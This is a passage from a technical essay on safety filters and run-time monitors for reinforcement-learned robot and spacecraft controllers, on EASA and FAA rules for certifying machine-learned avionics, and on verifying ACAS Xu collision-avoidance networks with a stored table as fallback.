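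One task was to balance a pendulum. The others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, starting 100 to 150 metres from the target and arriving at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The docking monitor enforced a speed limit that dropped as the spacecraft approached the target. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, and one monitor, which simulates the backup controller's path to check that recovery is still possible.

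| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Hamilton and colleagues found that removing the safety monitor after training sometimes hurt performance. In 2D docking, the success rate of controllers trained without a penalty fell from nine in ten to one in three when the monitor was removed. Training with the penalty made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. In 3D docking, penalised controllers did as well without the monitor as with it. An engineer could not have predicted from the tasks alone that removal would be harmless in the 3D version but not the 2D one.

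Success rates can also hide a loss of safety. Another monitor checks the spacecraft against a boundary worked out in advance. In 2D docking, unpenalised controllers succeeded 85% of the time with this monitor and 83% without it, but in an average unmonitored run of 230 steps, they broke a safety limit about 155 times. Penalised controllers broke one about once every 700 steps. An operator who counted only successful dockings would have judged both groups ready to fly without the monitor.

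### How dependence forms

When the robot is half a metre from the pillar, the filter makes it move forwards at 1 metre per second whether its controller commands 1, 1.5 or 3. All three commands therefore get the same reward, and training does not favour the safe one. If higher speed increases the reward elsewhere on the field, the controller may learn to command full speed everywhere and rely on the filter to brake. The robot also never hits a pillar during training, so the controller is never trained on the collisions that the filter prevents.

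Penalising the controller when the filter intervenes gives safe requests a higher reward than unsafe ones. In CBF-RL's navigation task, requesting 1.5 metres per second in this position would lose the controller about 113 points, while a full-speed step towards the goal gains about 20. Recording the filter's action as though the controller had chosen it works much less well. When Hamilton and colleagues tried this with PPO on the pendulum, the resulting controllers kept it upright for an average of only 65 out of 200 steps once the filter was off.

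This may also explain why the result varies with the seed. Without a penalty, a controller that brakes for itself and one that relies on the filter can earn the same reward, so chance determines which one training produces. Hamilton and colleagues also attribute dependence to the seed, citing the wide spread in their results. For success rates this is weak evidence, because any yes-or-no outcome that averages 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, even if the seed has no effect. The spread in reward scores is more suggestive. In 2D docking without a penalty, it grew from 0.4 with the filter to 15 without it, although it mixes differences between controllers with differences between test runs. If dependence does vary with the seed, a test without the filter applies only to the controller tested, and an engineer who retrains the controller has to test it again.

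The size of the penalty matters too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight and scored how closely they followed it, with a maximum score of 250. The filter kept each drone inside a space slightly smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the rules. With a penalty weight of 1, the drones averaged 214 with the filter and only 31 without it. With a weight of 10, they averaged 211 either way. The heavier penalty prepared the controller to fly without the filter and lowered its score with the filter by only 3 points, so it is worth considering even for an operator who plans to keep the filter, in case the filter fails.

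Every version broke the limits with the filter off, including those that flew well and those trained with the heaviest penalties, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues concluded that operators should not remove the filter even after training with penalties.

Penalizing an agent for unsafe moves can also fail to teach it to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the game Snake in which an agent has to move close to its opponent to cut it off. A shield blocked risky moves during training, and in one training setup the agent lost 100 points for each blocked move. In 1,000 games without the shield, the agent trained without it committed fewer violations than any agent trained with it. A likely reason is that the shield blocks a move several steps before the collision it might cause, so the agent has trouble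 connecting the penalty with the danger.

Withdrawing the shield gradually gives the agent some of the missing experience while it is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), some agents lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 training episodes, while others had it withdrawn gradually, with the probability that it was active falling from one to zero. The agents that lost it gradually performed about as well as agents that kept it. They still committed some violations, but considerably fewer than agents that never had a shield.

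Training with a filter is not obviously the best way to get a controller that works without one. Across all their set-ups, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent performance without a filter from controllers that had trained without one and lost reward for each violation. The filter's clearest benefit is during training. In the drone simulations, controllers broke the limits on 67% to 83% of training steps without the filter, compared with about 0.2% with it. That difference matters much more for a robot learning in a real room than for one learning in a simulator.

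### When the filter never steps in

If a filter never changes an action during a run, the run would have gone the same way without it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Learn With Imagination* and build a training method on it. Their filter corrects each unsafe action, and the simulator calculates how much less safe the robot would have been under the original action. Training pushes this "imaginary cost" towards zero. In their tests, the filter's interventions fell almost to zero, and controllers running without it committed almost no violations.

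The result suggests that an operator can safely gather evidence for removal by leaving the filter on and logging every intervention. If the filter never intervenes in 300 independent runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that removing it would change no more than about 1% of runs. Unlike the Therac-20's accident record, a log with no interventions is evidence about the controller alone, because the filter did not affect the runs.

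That bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. The proof by Sun and colleagues requires that the filter never intervene on any path the controller could take, but their training method aims only for an average penalty of zero. They also assume that the simulator matches the real robot exactly.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a monitor that rarely intervenes can become necessary when the system changes. Its controllers learned to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, with a run-time assurance monitor active during training and use. For a cart balancing a pole, the monitor intervened in only 0.04% of decisions, but this rose to about 14% when the system's mass was reduced by 30%. Every run still ended safely because the monitor took over when needed.

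Training across a wide range of masses removed this sensitivity, so engineers can prepare for changes they foresee. A simulated quadcopter needed no interventions, even when its mass was changed or its thrust was disturbed. Haroon and colleagues still describe this as a property of the controller under the tested conditions rather than a guarantee, and they keep the monitor.

### The reasons for removal

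Yang and colleagues give three reasons for doing without a runtime filter: it takes computing power, needs accurate measurements, and can make a robot too cautious.

The first reason depends on the filter. Some filters plan several steps ahead and solve an optimisation problem for each action, and one of these made each training step about five times slower in the drone simulations. But CBF-RL's filter is the short formula given earlier, which a robot's computer can evaluate almost instantly. More elaborate filters can also run on board. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot played a touchdown game against a person while its computer ran a learned filter 50 times a second, the same rate as the humanoid's controller in CBF-RL.

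Noisy measurements are a more serious problem. If the robot overestimates its gap to the pillar by 10 centimetres, then with α at 2 per second the filter allows it to approach 0.2 metres per second too fast. Yang and colleagues argue that a trained network can learn to choose safe actions from noisy readings. An engineer can also subtract the likely error from h, which makes the robot slower. Switching the filter off does not improve the measurements, and a bad reading can cause the network to make errors too.

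The argument for removing the filter is strongest for the stairs, where h is the distance from the robot's foot to the next riser. The simulator knows this distance exactly, but the real robot has no sensor that detects the stairs and climbs using feedback from its joints, so the filter could not compute h unless a sensor were added. The argument does not apply to the obstacle course, where a camera located the obstacles and Yang and colleagues could plot h throughout the run.

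Over-caution comes partly from adding a filter to a controller trained without one. The controller keeps choosing forbidden actions and the filter keeps blocking them, which can make the robot jerk back and forth. Wu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation by adding their filter to four controllers trained without it. In the symmetric version of the game, the share of games without a safety violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates barely changed. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one controller's win rate fell from 68% to 46%. The controller trained with the filter won most often in both versions.

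*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that blocks every action after which the robot's safety could no longer be guaranteed, and changes nothing else. A controller that trains behind this filter can still use any safe behaviour and earn the same reward for it, and the robot stays safe whatever action the controller selects. The best performance with the filter therefore equals the best that any safe controller could achieve. In simulated driving tasks with five seeds each, controllers trained this way matched or beat those trained without a filter, and one of the two filters allowed no violations.

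The theorem weakens the performance argument for removal, but it applies only if the same filter stays in place. The controller can output any action because the filter will correct it, so a controller that is optimal with the filter may crash immediately without it. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter, which engineers can only approximate for complicated robots. When Wu and colleagues tested their robot against a person, it still broke a safety rule in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender.

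*FAITH* (2026) trains a controller for complex robots behind a learned safety filter, with no safety term in the reward, as in the filter-only version of CBF-RL. The filter stays on when the robot is deployed. The method's safety proof still does not guarantee that the deployed robot is safe, because the learned filter only approximates the one in the proof.

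## Aviation rules for learned components: when assurance can replace a monitor

Unlike a researcher who takes the filter off a laboratory robot, a manufacturer that wants to fly a learned controller must first persuade a regulator. European regulators have been drafting guidance since 2021 on how much evidence such a controller needs and when the aircraft needs another layer of protection. They start by considering how a failure would affect the people on board.

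### From severity to assurance level

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions, suppose that each one stops working or goes wrong unnoticed, and classify the worst effect in each phase of flight. That classification sets the development assurance level. Level A applies if a failure could be catastrophic, B if it would be hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would not affect safety.

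Developers must complete more verification tasks at level A than at level C, and people independent of the developers must check more of the results. Regulators rely on this process because testing cannot directly show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

In research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked through a hypothetical example of a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three estimates, and the autopilot steers. The researchers classed both loss of steering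 and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so the system needs level A. They gave it the same level whether or not a person could override the autopilot.

### Why a network cannot be traced to its requirements

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code to meet them and test the code against them. Tracing the requirements down to the code shows that nothing is missing. Developers must also be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves, which shows that the program contains nothing unnecessary. This second check should expose leftovers such as the alignment function that had no use after lift-off and brought down the first Ariane 5.

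The parts of a trained network can't be traced to individual requirements in the same way. The network in the runway example has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, and training tuned them all together to reduce the average error on 179,327 images. No group of them implements a requirement such as "work at night". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe such functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that existing practices contain no assurance requirements for learning from data.

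*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European report, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper takes this to mean that a network may give different outputs for the same input. That is misleading for a network with fixed weights, which will normally give the same answer to the same picture. The statistical part is the evidence, because the developer knows how often the network was right on a sample of pictures but cannot point to the lines of code that will make it right on the next one.

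### EASA's four blocks

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which proposes a way to fill this gap. EASA may refer to the paper in individual certification projects, though it is not binding law.

Issue 02 covers two levels of AI, which are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA left Level 3, where the person is remote or absent, for a later issue.

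The scheme has four blocks:

- **Trustworthiness analysis.** The applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. EASA always requires this block in full, while the depth of the other three depends on the AI level and on how critical the function is.
- **AI assurance.** This covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service.
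- **Human factors.** The applicant shows that the crew can work with the system, for example that it explains its outputs in time for them to act and tolerates their mistakes.
- **Safety risk mitigation.** This deals with the risk that remains when the applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability.

Learning assurance replaces the tracing used for ordinary software. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and remain robust. Much of the scrutiny therefore moves from the code to the data.

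The runway example shows why the data need so much attention. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together cut the night score to 15.7, still about four times the afternoon score. All the images came from one simulated aircraft on one simulated runway, so the results don't show how well either network would perform at another airport.

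EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain (ODD) and show that their evidence covers all of it. It suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking each one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out how hard this becomes as the number of conditions grows. Eight conditions, each split into ten bands, produce 100 million boxes, and the runway network's training images could cover fewer than one in 500 of them.

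Another objective, LM-04, asks the applicant to put a limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. A basic result from learning theory shows the difficulty. Count an estimate as an error if it falls outside some tolerance. For a network stored in b bits and trained on n independent examples, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate, with 95% confidence, by no more than

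√[(b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n].

At 32 bits per number, the runway network is about 73,000 bits, and the formula allows a gap of up to 38 percentage points. For a network with a million weights trained on the same images, the result is above 100%, which is no use to the applicant. Sharper formulas exist, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still consider the bounds from learning theory too loose for large networks.

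Testing the finished network on images it was not trained on gives a much tighter bound. By the rule of three, if the network made no errors on the 26,396 test images, its error rate on similar images would be below about 1 in 9,000. That is useful evidence for a system that warns a pilot, but far weaker than a catastrophic failure condition requires.

### The risk that remains

EASA gives two reasons for the safety risk mitigation block in section C.5 of Issue 02. The first is that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, so an applicant may meet some objectives for learning assurance and explainability only in part, which leaves a residual risk. The second is that AI is new to aviation, so EASA wants precautions in place until operators have gained experience with it in service.

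The block has two objectives. Under SRM-01, once the applicant has defined the work for the other blocks, it must decide whether the coverage of the explainability and learning assurance objectives is sufficient. If not, the system needs "an additional dedicated layer of protection". EASA lists what the applicant should take into account:

- how fully it has covered explainability;
- how fully it has covered learning assurance;
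- any relevant experience in service;
- the AI level, since a system with more authority is more likely to need the layer;
- how critical the learned component's function is.

Under SRM-02, the applicant must provide whatever protection SRM-01 calls for. One option, close to the Simplex arrangement, is to monitor the learned component's output, disable the component when necessary and recover with a traditional backup system. Another is to let the user switch the function off when its errors become a distraction. The protection then goes through the safety assessment, which may require it to be independent of the learned component.

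EASA allows this layer to make up for partial coverage of explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. For example, if the developer of the runway system never analysed what happens when a camera fails, adding a monitor would not make up for the missing analysis.

### Whether full assurance makes the layer unnecessary

As worded, EASA's objective SRM-01 calls for no additional layer, such as a monitor, if the applicant has sufficiently covered learning assurance and explainability. Under that condition, evidence gathered before deployment can replace a monitor. EASA has not attached a number to "sufficient", so the applicant and the regulator have to settle what it means for each system.

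The condition will be hard to meet for large networks. An applicant that cannot produce a useful bound for LM-04 has only partly covered learning assurance, and the extra layer is meant for such partial coverage. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem for a simplified collision-avoidance system by checking the network at every point of a grid of inputs and storing the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. The same check is not possible for a runway camera, because nobody can list every picture it might take.

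Service experience can strengthen the case for removing a monitor, but experience gained with the monitor running is weak evidence unless the operator has logged and examined every intervention. Without that review, the monitor may hide the component's faults, as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks hid faults in its software.

A system may also need protection for reasons unrelated to learning. European rules for large aeroplanes, which SRM-01 does not override, do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A computer that steers an aircraft therefore needs a backup in case its hardware fails, even if its software is perfect.

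Paul and colleagues show how hard it is to make the argument from pre-deployment evidence alone. They tried to build a safety argument for the runway network at level A around three claims:

- the requirements capture what the people commissioning the system want;
- the network meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions;
- nothing in the network beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect.

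They had the most trouble with the last claim, because engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and match them to requirements. They also accepted that the network might receive a normal image unlike any in its training data and give a wrong answer. No requirement on the network could rule this out, so they required the flight management system to announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The argument was meant to rest mainly on evidence from design and training, but it ended up depending on a check outside the network.

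The check will not trigger the warning when all three estimates are wrong but agree. Paul and colleagues describe a single trained model for the example, and if all three cameras feed copies of it, an image that misleads one copy may well mislead the others in the same way. The warning also helps only if somebody or something can take over, so the version without a human supervisor would need an automatic response.

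SRM-01 is written for an applicant designing a system, but its logic also applies to a manufacturer that later wants to remove a layer. If the layer made up for incomplete learning assurance, the manufacturer would have to supply the missing evidence first. Years of safe flights would be relevant, but they would not by themselves document how the training data were chosen or establish a bound on errors in rare conditions.

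### The two highest levels

For now, this route is not available for the most dangerous functions. EASA stated in Issue 02 that it would initially accept no learned components containing items at assurance levels A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. Its reasons were that there was little operational experience with the guidance and that nobody had yet worked out acceptable ways to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers, EASA would accept only level D.

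An applicant can therefore use full learning assurance instead of the extra layer only if the learned item is at level C or below. Paul and colleagues place the runway system at level A, so it would not qualify even with a monitor.

EASA also said that developers should not use redundancy to lower the required level for items inside an AI constituent, the package that contains the learned model and the conventional software around it. In conventional design, the industry guideline ARP4754A allows this reduction. If two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the developer can build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. EASA will reconsider its position when it has more experience with the technology.

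Without this restriction, a manufacturer might add a simple monitor at level A and reassign the network to level C to avoid the ban on learned items at the top two levels. But the wording applies to items within the constituent, so it is less clear whether a monitor outside the constituent could justify a lower level for the whole constituent. If it could, a learned controller might be allowed to perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic, but only with the monitor in place.

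### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn its guidance into detailed specifications, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal is limited to AI Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation among the proposal's main elements, so the last of the four blocks remains in the framework. A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

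NPA 2025-07 leaves for later reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the robots and simulated spacecraft in the previous section. EASA (2026) addressed this method in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it released in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers Level 3 systems, which operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

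Many of the learning assurance objectives carry over. Christensen and colleagues found that the objective on verifying a trained model against its requirements is almost identical in wording. The generalisation objective, LM-04, is now split between a bound derived in advance and a check of the finished model. This helps developers who can test a model exhaustively, but large networks still cannot meet the requirement for a bound in advance.

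*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to supervise a Level 3 system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent automatic system replaces the human supervisor. An operator that removes the human supervisor would then have to replace that person with another safeguard.

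The essay also presents safety risk mitigation as a way to manage automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. In Issue 02, safety risk mitigation dealt with partial coverage of two sets of objectives. If the essay is right, the purpose of mitigation has grown, and a Level 3 system may now need it even with complete learning assurance.

Another proposal would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall by preventing accidents. Littlewood and Rushby reason similarly when they compare the harm a safeguard prevents with the harm it causes. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a set floor, and an EASA board would decide each case. This seems to be separate from the reduction that Issue 02 ruled out, because it rewards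 a safety benefit rather than a redundant design. The proposal would reduce the assurance work required, but would not in itself permit removing a monitor.

The draft also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before operators depend on it. If the learned component makes decisions that nobody acts on, the record shows what it would have done without help from a monitor. That would avoid the problem with the Therac-20's record, although it would not show how the system performs after its own mistakes have taken effect.

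In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The paper describes NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but gives no date for accepting learned items at levels A and B.

### When the monitor carries the assurance

The full title of ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard mentioned earlier, describes methods to "safely bound behavior of aircraft systems containing complex functions". Developers assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which must keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever the complex function does, so they do not have to show that the function itself is correct.

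EASA's extra layer and an F3269 monitor may use identical equipment, but they have different roles in the safety argument. Under Issue 02, the extra layer covers what is missing after the applicant has done much of the learning assurance, whereas the argument under F3269 need not depend on learning assurance.

In the two-layer formula, the risk is p × m, where p is the controller's error rate and m is the share of errors that get past the monitor and fallback. A developer who makes no claim about the controller has to set p at 1. If the developer has shown that m is at most 1 in 100,000, the risk is still at most 1 in 100,000 per demand, however bad the controller is. Removing the monitor leaves only p, so the developer can no longer rule out an error on every demand.

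The controller may be excellent. If it errs once in a million demands, flying without the monitor would be safer than the approved figure implies. But the approval contains no evidence of this, so the manufacturer would have to make a new case based on learning assurance. Some of the evidence may be hard to recover, because a manufacturer that never had to justify its choice of training data may not have recorded which conditions the data covered or which examples it threw out.

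The manufacturer would also have to produce new evidence each time it retrained the controller.

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation organisations. In its September paper, EASA writes that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on those outputs in safety-related work without checking them, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk, which requires the organisation to produce evidence about the tool.

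F3269 is limited in practice because a monitor needs a boundary it can calculate and reliable measurements. This is feasible for a controller that must keep an aircraft above the ground or away from a fixed area. It is harder for the runway network, which estimates the aircraft's position. A monitor could check that estimate against an independent position signal, but if the signal were accurate and always available, the aircraft might not need the network.

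The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for an independent check. *GURU* (2026) cites evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable when its inputs differ from the training data, which is when such a check is most useful. The case for relying on learning assurance is therefore strongest for perception systems, whose inputs are also among the hardest to cover completely.

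### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, treats systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge for safety assurance. Paul and colleagues report that the agency wants applicants to use existing standards where these fit, and that the FAA and NASA are considering the three-claim method from the runway study as an alternative for software the standards do not cover. Their study does not set FAA policy.

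The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed run-time assurance, plans for handling failures in flight, and ways to verify learned systems. The report recommends new standards and certification processes designed for AI, as well as more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that assurance frameworks need significant advances before they can support AI in safety-critical aircraft systems, which gives manufacturers little encouragement to replace monitors with current assurance methods.

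Both regulators have taken part in discussions about an industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to develop it in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

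ED-324 will not be sufficient for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for them, with a target date of June 2027. Even if both documents are published on time, manufacturers of these controllers will have a list of gaps but no agreed way to fill them.

### What regulators have approved

Engineers have shown that conventional assurance processes can work for some learned systems up to level C. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies runway signs, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient at higher levels. These demonstrations show that a developer could assemble the necessary evidence, but they are not approvals to fly.

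In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to go to systems that warn of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A warning system leaves the pilot in control, so the pilot may still notice a danger it misses and can ignore a false alarm.

No aviation regulator appears to have approved a learned controller to perform a critical function without a monitor. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no such approval. Under the limits in Issue 02, the agency would not accept an application for a learned item at level A or B, regardless of the training-time evidence.

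## A neural network for collision avoidance with the original table kept as backup

Engineers could check a learned component completely if they had the right answer for every input it might receive. Collision avoidance comes close to this. ACAS X, a family of systems developed under the FAA's lead, looks up its advice in a table that the developers calculate in advance. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. They then worked out for which inputs a network is accurate enough to use without the table.

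### The table and its copy

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Its developers describe an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next situations, each with a known probability. A computer uses this model to score every piece of advice in every situation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and issues the advice with the best score.

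ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The choice depends on the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

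According to Christensen and colleagues, the original calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the developers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it still took up more than 2 GB, but a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A set of 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time band, needs less than 3 MB.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this saving has a drawback, because networks alone lose some of the table's information and so sometimes give different advice. But engineers can find these errors by comparing the network's advice with the table's.

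### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

Each hidden node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Take a tiny network with one input x and two such nodes, whose output is

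max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

If x is positive, the right-hand term is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, the left-hand term is zero and the output is again x. These two cases are enough to show that the output lies between −1 and 1 for all of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these nodes, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that splits a node into cases only when necessary. Often, the solver had to split only about 10% of the nodes.

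One of the proven properties is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft. The property covers cases where the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The solver searched for an input that would violate the property and showed that none existed for any of the 42 networks tested, which took just under eight hours in total. Another of the ten properties failed, and the solver produced an input on which the network's advice differed from the table's.

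The proof about the head-on intruder offers limited reassurance. The two aircraft approach at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a sequence of advisories and how the aircraft respond.

### From single answers to whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed whole encounters in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They built two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and proved that the networks in both avoided collisions under the modelled conditions.

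The more realistic ACAS Xu prototype did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the later one. If this process reaches a distance beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the networks can steer an aircraft from a safe start into a near collision. Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of situations finite, then replayed the near collisions on the original networks without rounding.

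The search found near collisions within a minute, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that turn immediately and an intruder that flies straight. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back. The search tested the prototype networks on which Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties.

Random tests could easily have missed such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, they found an average of 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million runs, so about 93% of test campaigns of that size would have found none.

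They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found a near collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks the distance between aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks.

Later work extended the proofs to flights of any length. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a proven rule that defines which actions are safe in each situation, then check that the network never chooses any other action. For networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, the check succeeded in some scenarios. In others, it produced a complete list of the regions where the network could choose an unsafe action. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or build a fallback.

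### How the safety net works

If engineers know where a network goes wrong, they can keep the table for only those situations. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) call this design a safety net in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Most of the work is done before the flight.

1. **Divide the situations into boxes.** The edges of each box are values for which the table has entries. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that they were at the same altitude. That left distance, direction and heading, and produced 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would have taken about 37 billion.
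2. **Compare the network with the table.** For each box, the engineers list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. A verification tool then finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside. The box passes if all of these are on the table's list. A fast tool confirms the easy boxes, and slower, exact solvers handle those it cannot decide.
3. **Store the exceptions.** The engineers copy the table's entries for every box that failed into the safety net and leave the rest of the table out of the aircraft.
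4. **Choose in flight.** A small program checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's entry. Otherwise it runs the network.

Unlike a Simplex monitor, this check examines only the situation and not the command, because the engineers have already compared the answers.

The comparison is loose where the table's advice changes. If a box has "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may give either answer anywhere in the box and still pass. In about 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so the network has to match it.

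### The 2026 study of size and accuracy

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a study of how to build safety nets for HCAS and VCAS. They compared the networks with the tables at individual grid points instead of in boxes. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, about 2.2 million in total, and VCAS has nine networks with about 4 million points each, or about 36 million.

The networks were tested on the same points they were trained on. This was acceptable because the aim was to memorise the table, and those points made up the whole grid. It would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training data and still fail on other points.

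The study compared networks of different depths and widths, three types of node and two ways of presenting the answers, with five training runs for each combination. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Training a network to pick the best advisory rather than reproduce all the scores typically cut the number of stored exceptions by a factor of at least ten, especially for small networks. None of these choices affects whether the finished system matches the table, though a worse network needs more stored exceptions.

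| System | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total | Grid points the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (turns) | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VCAS (climbs and descents) | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

(One MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.)

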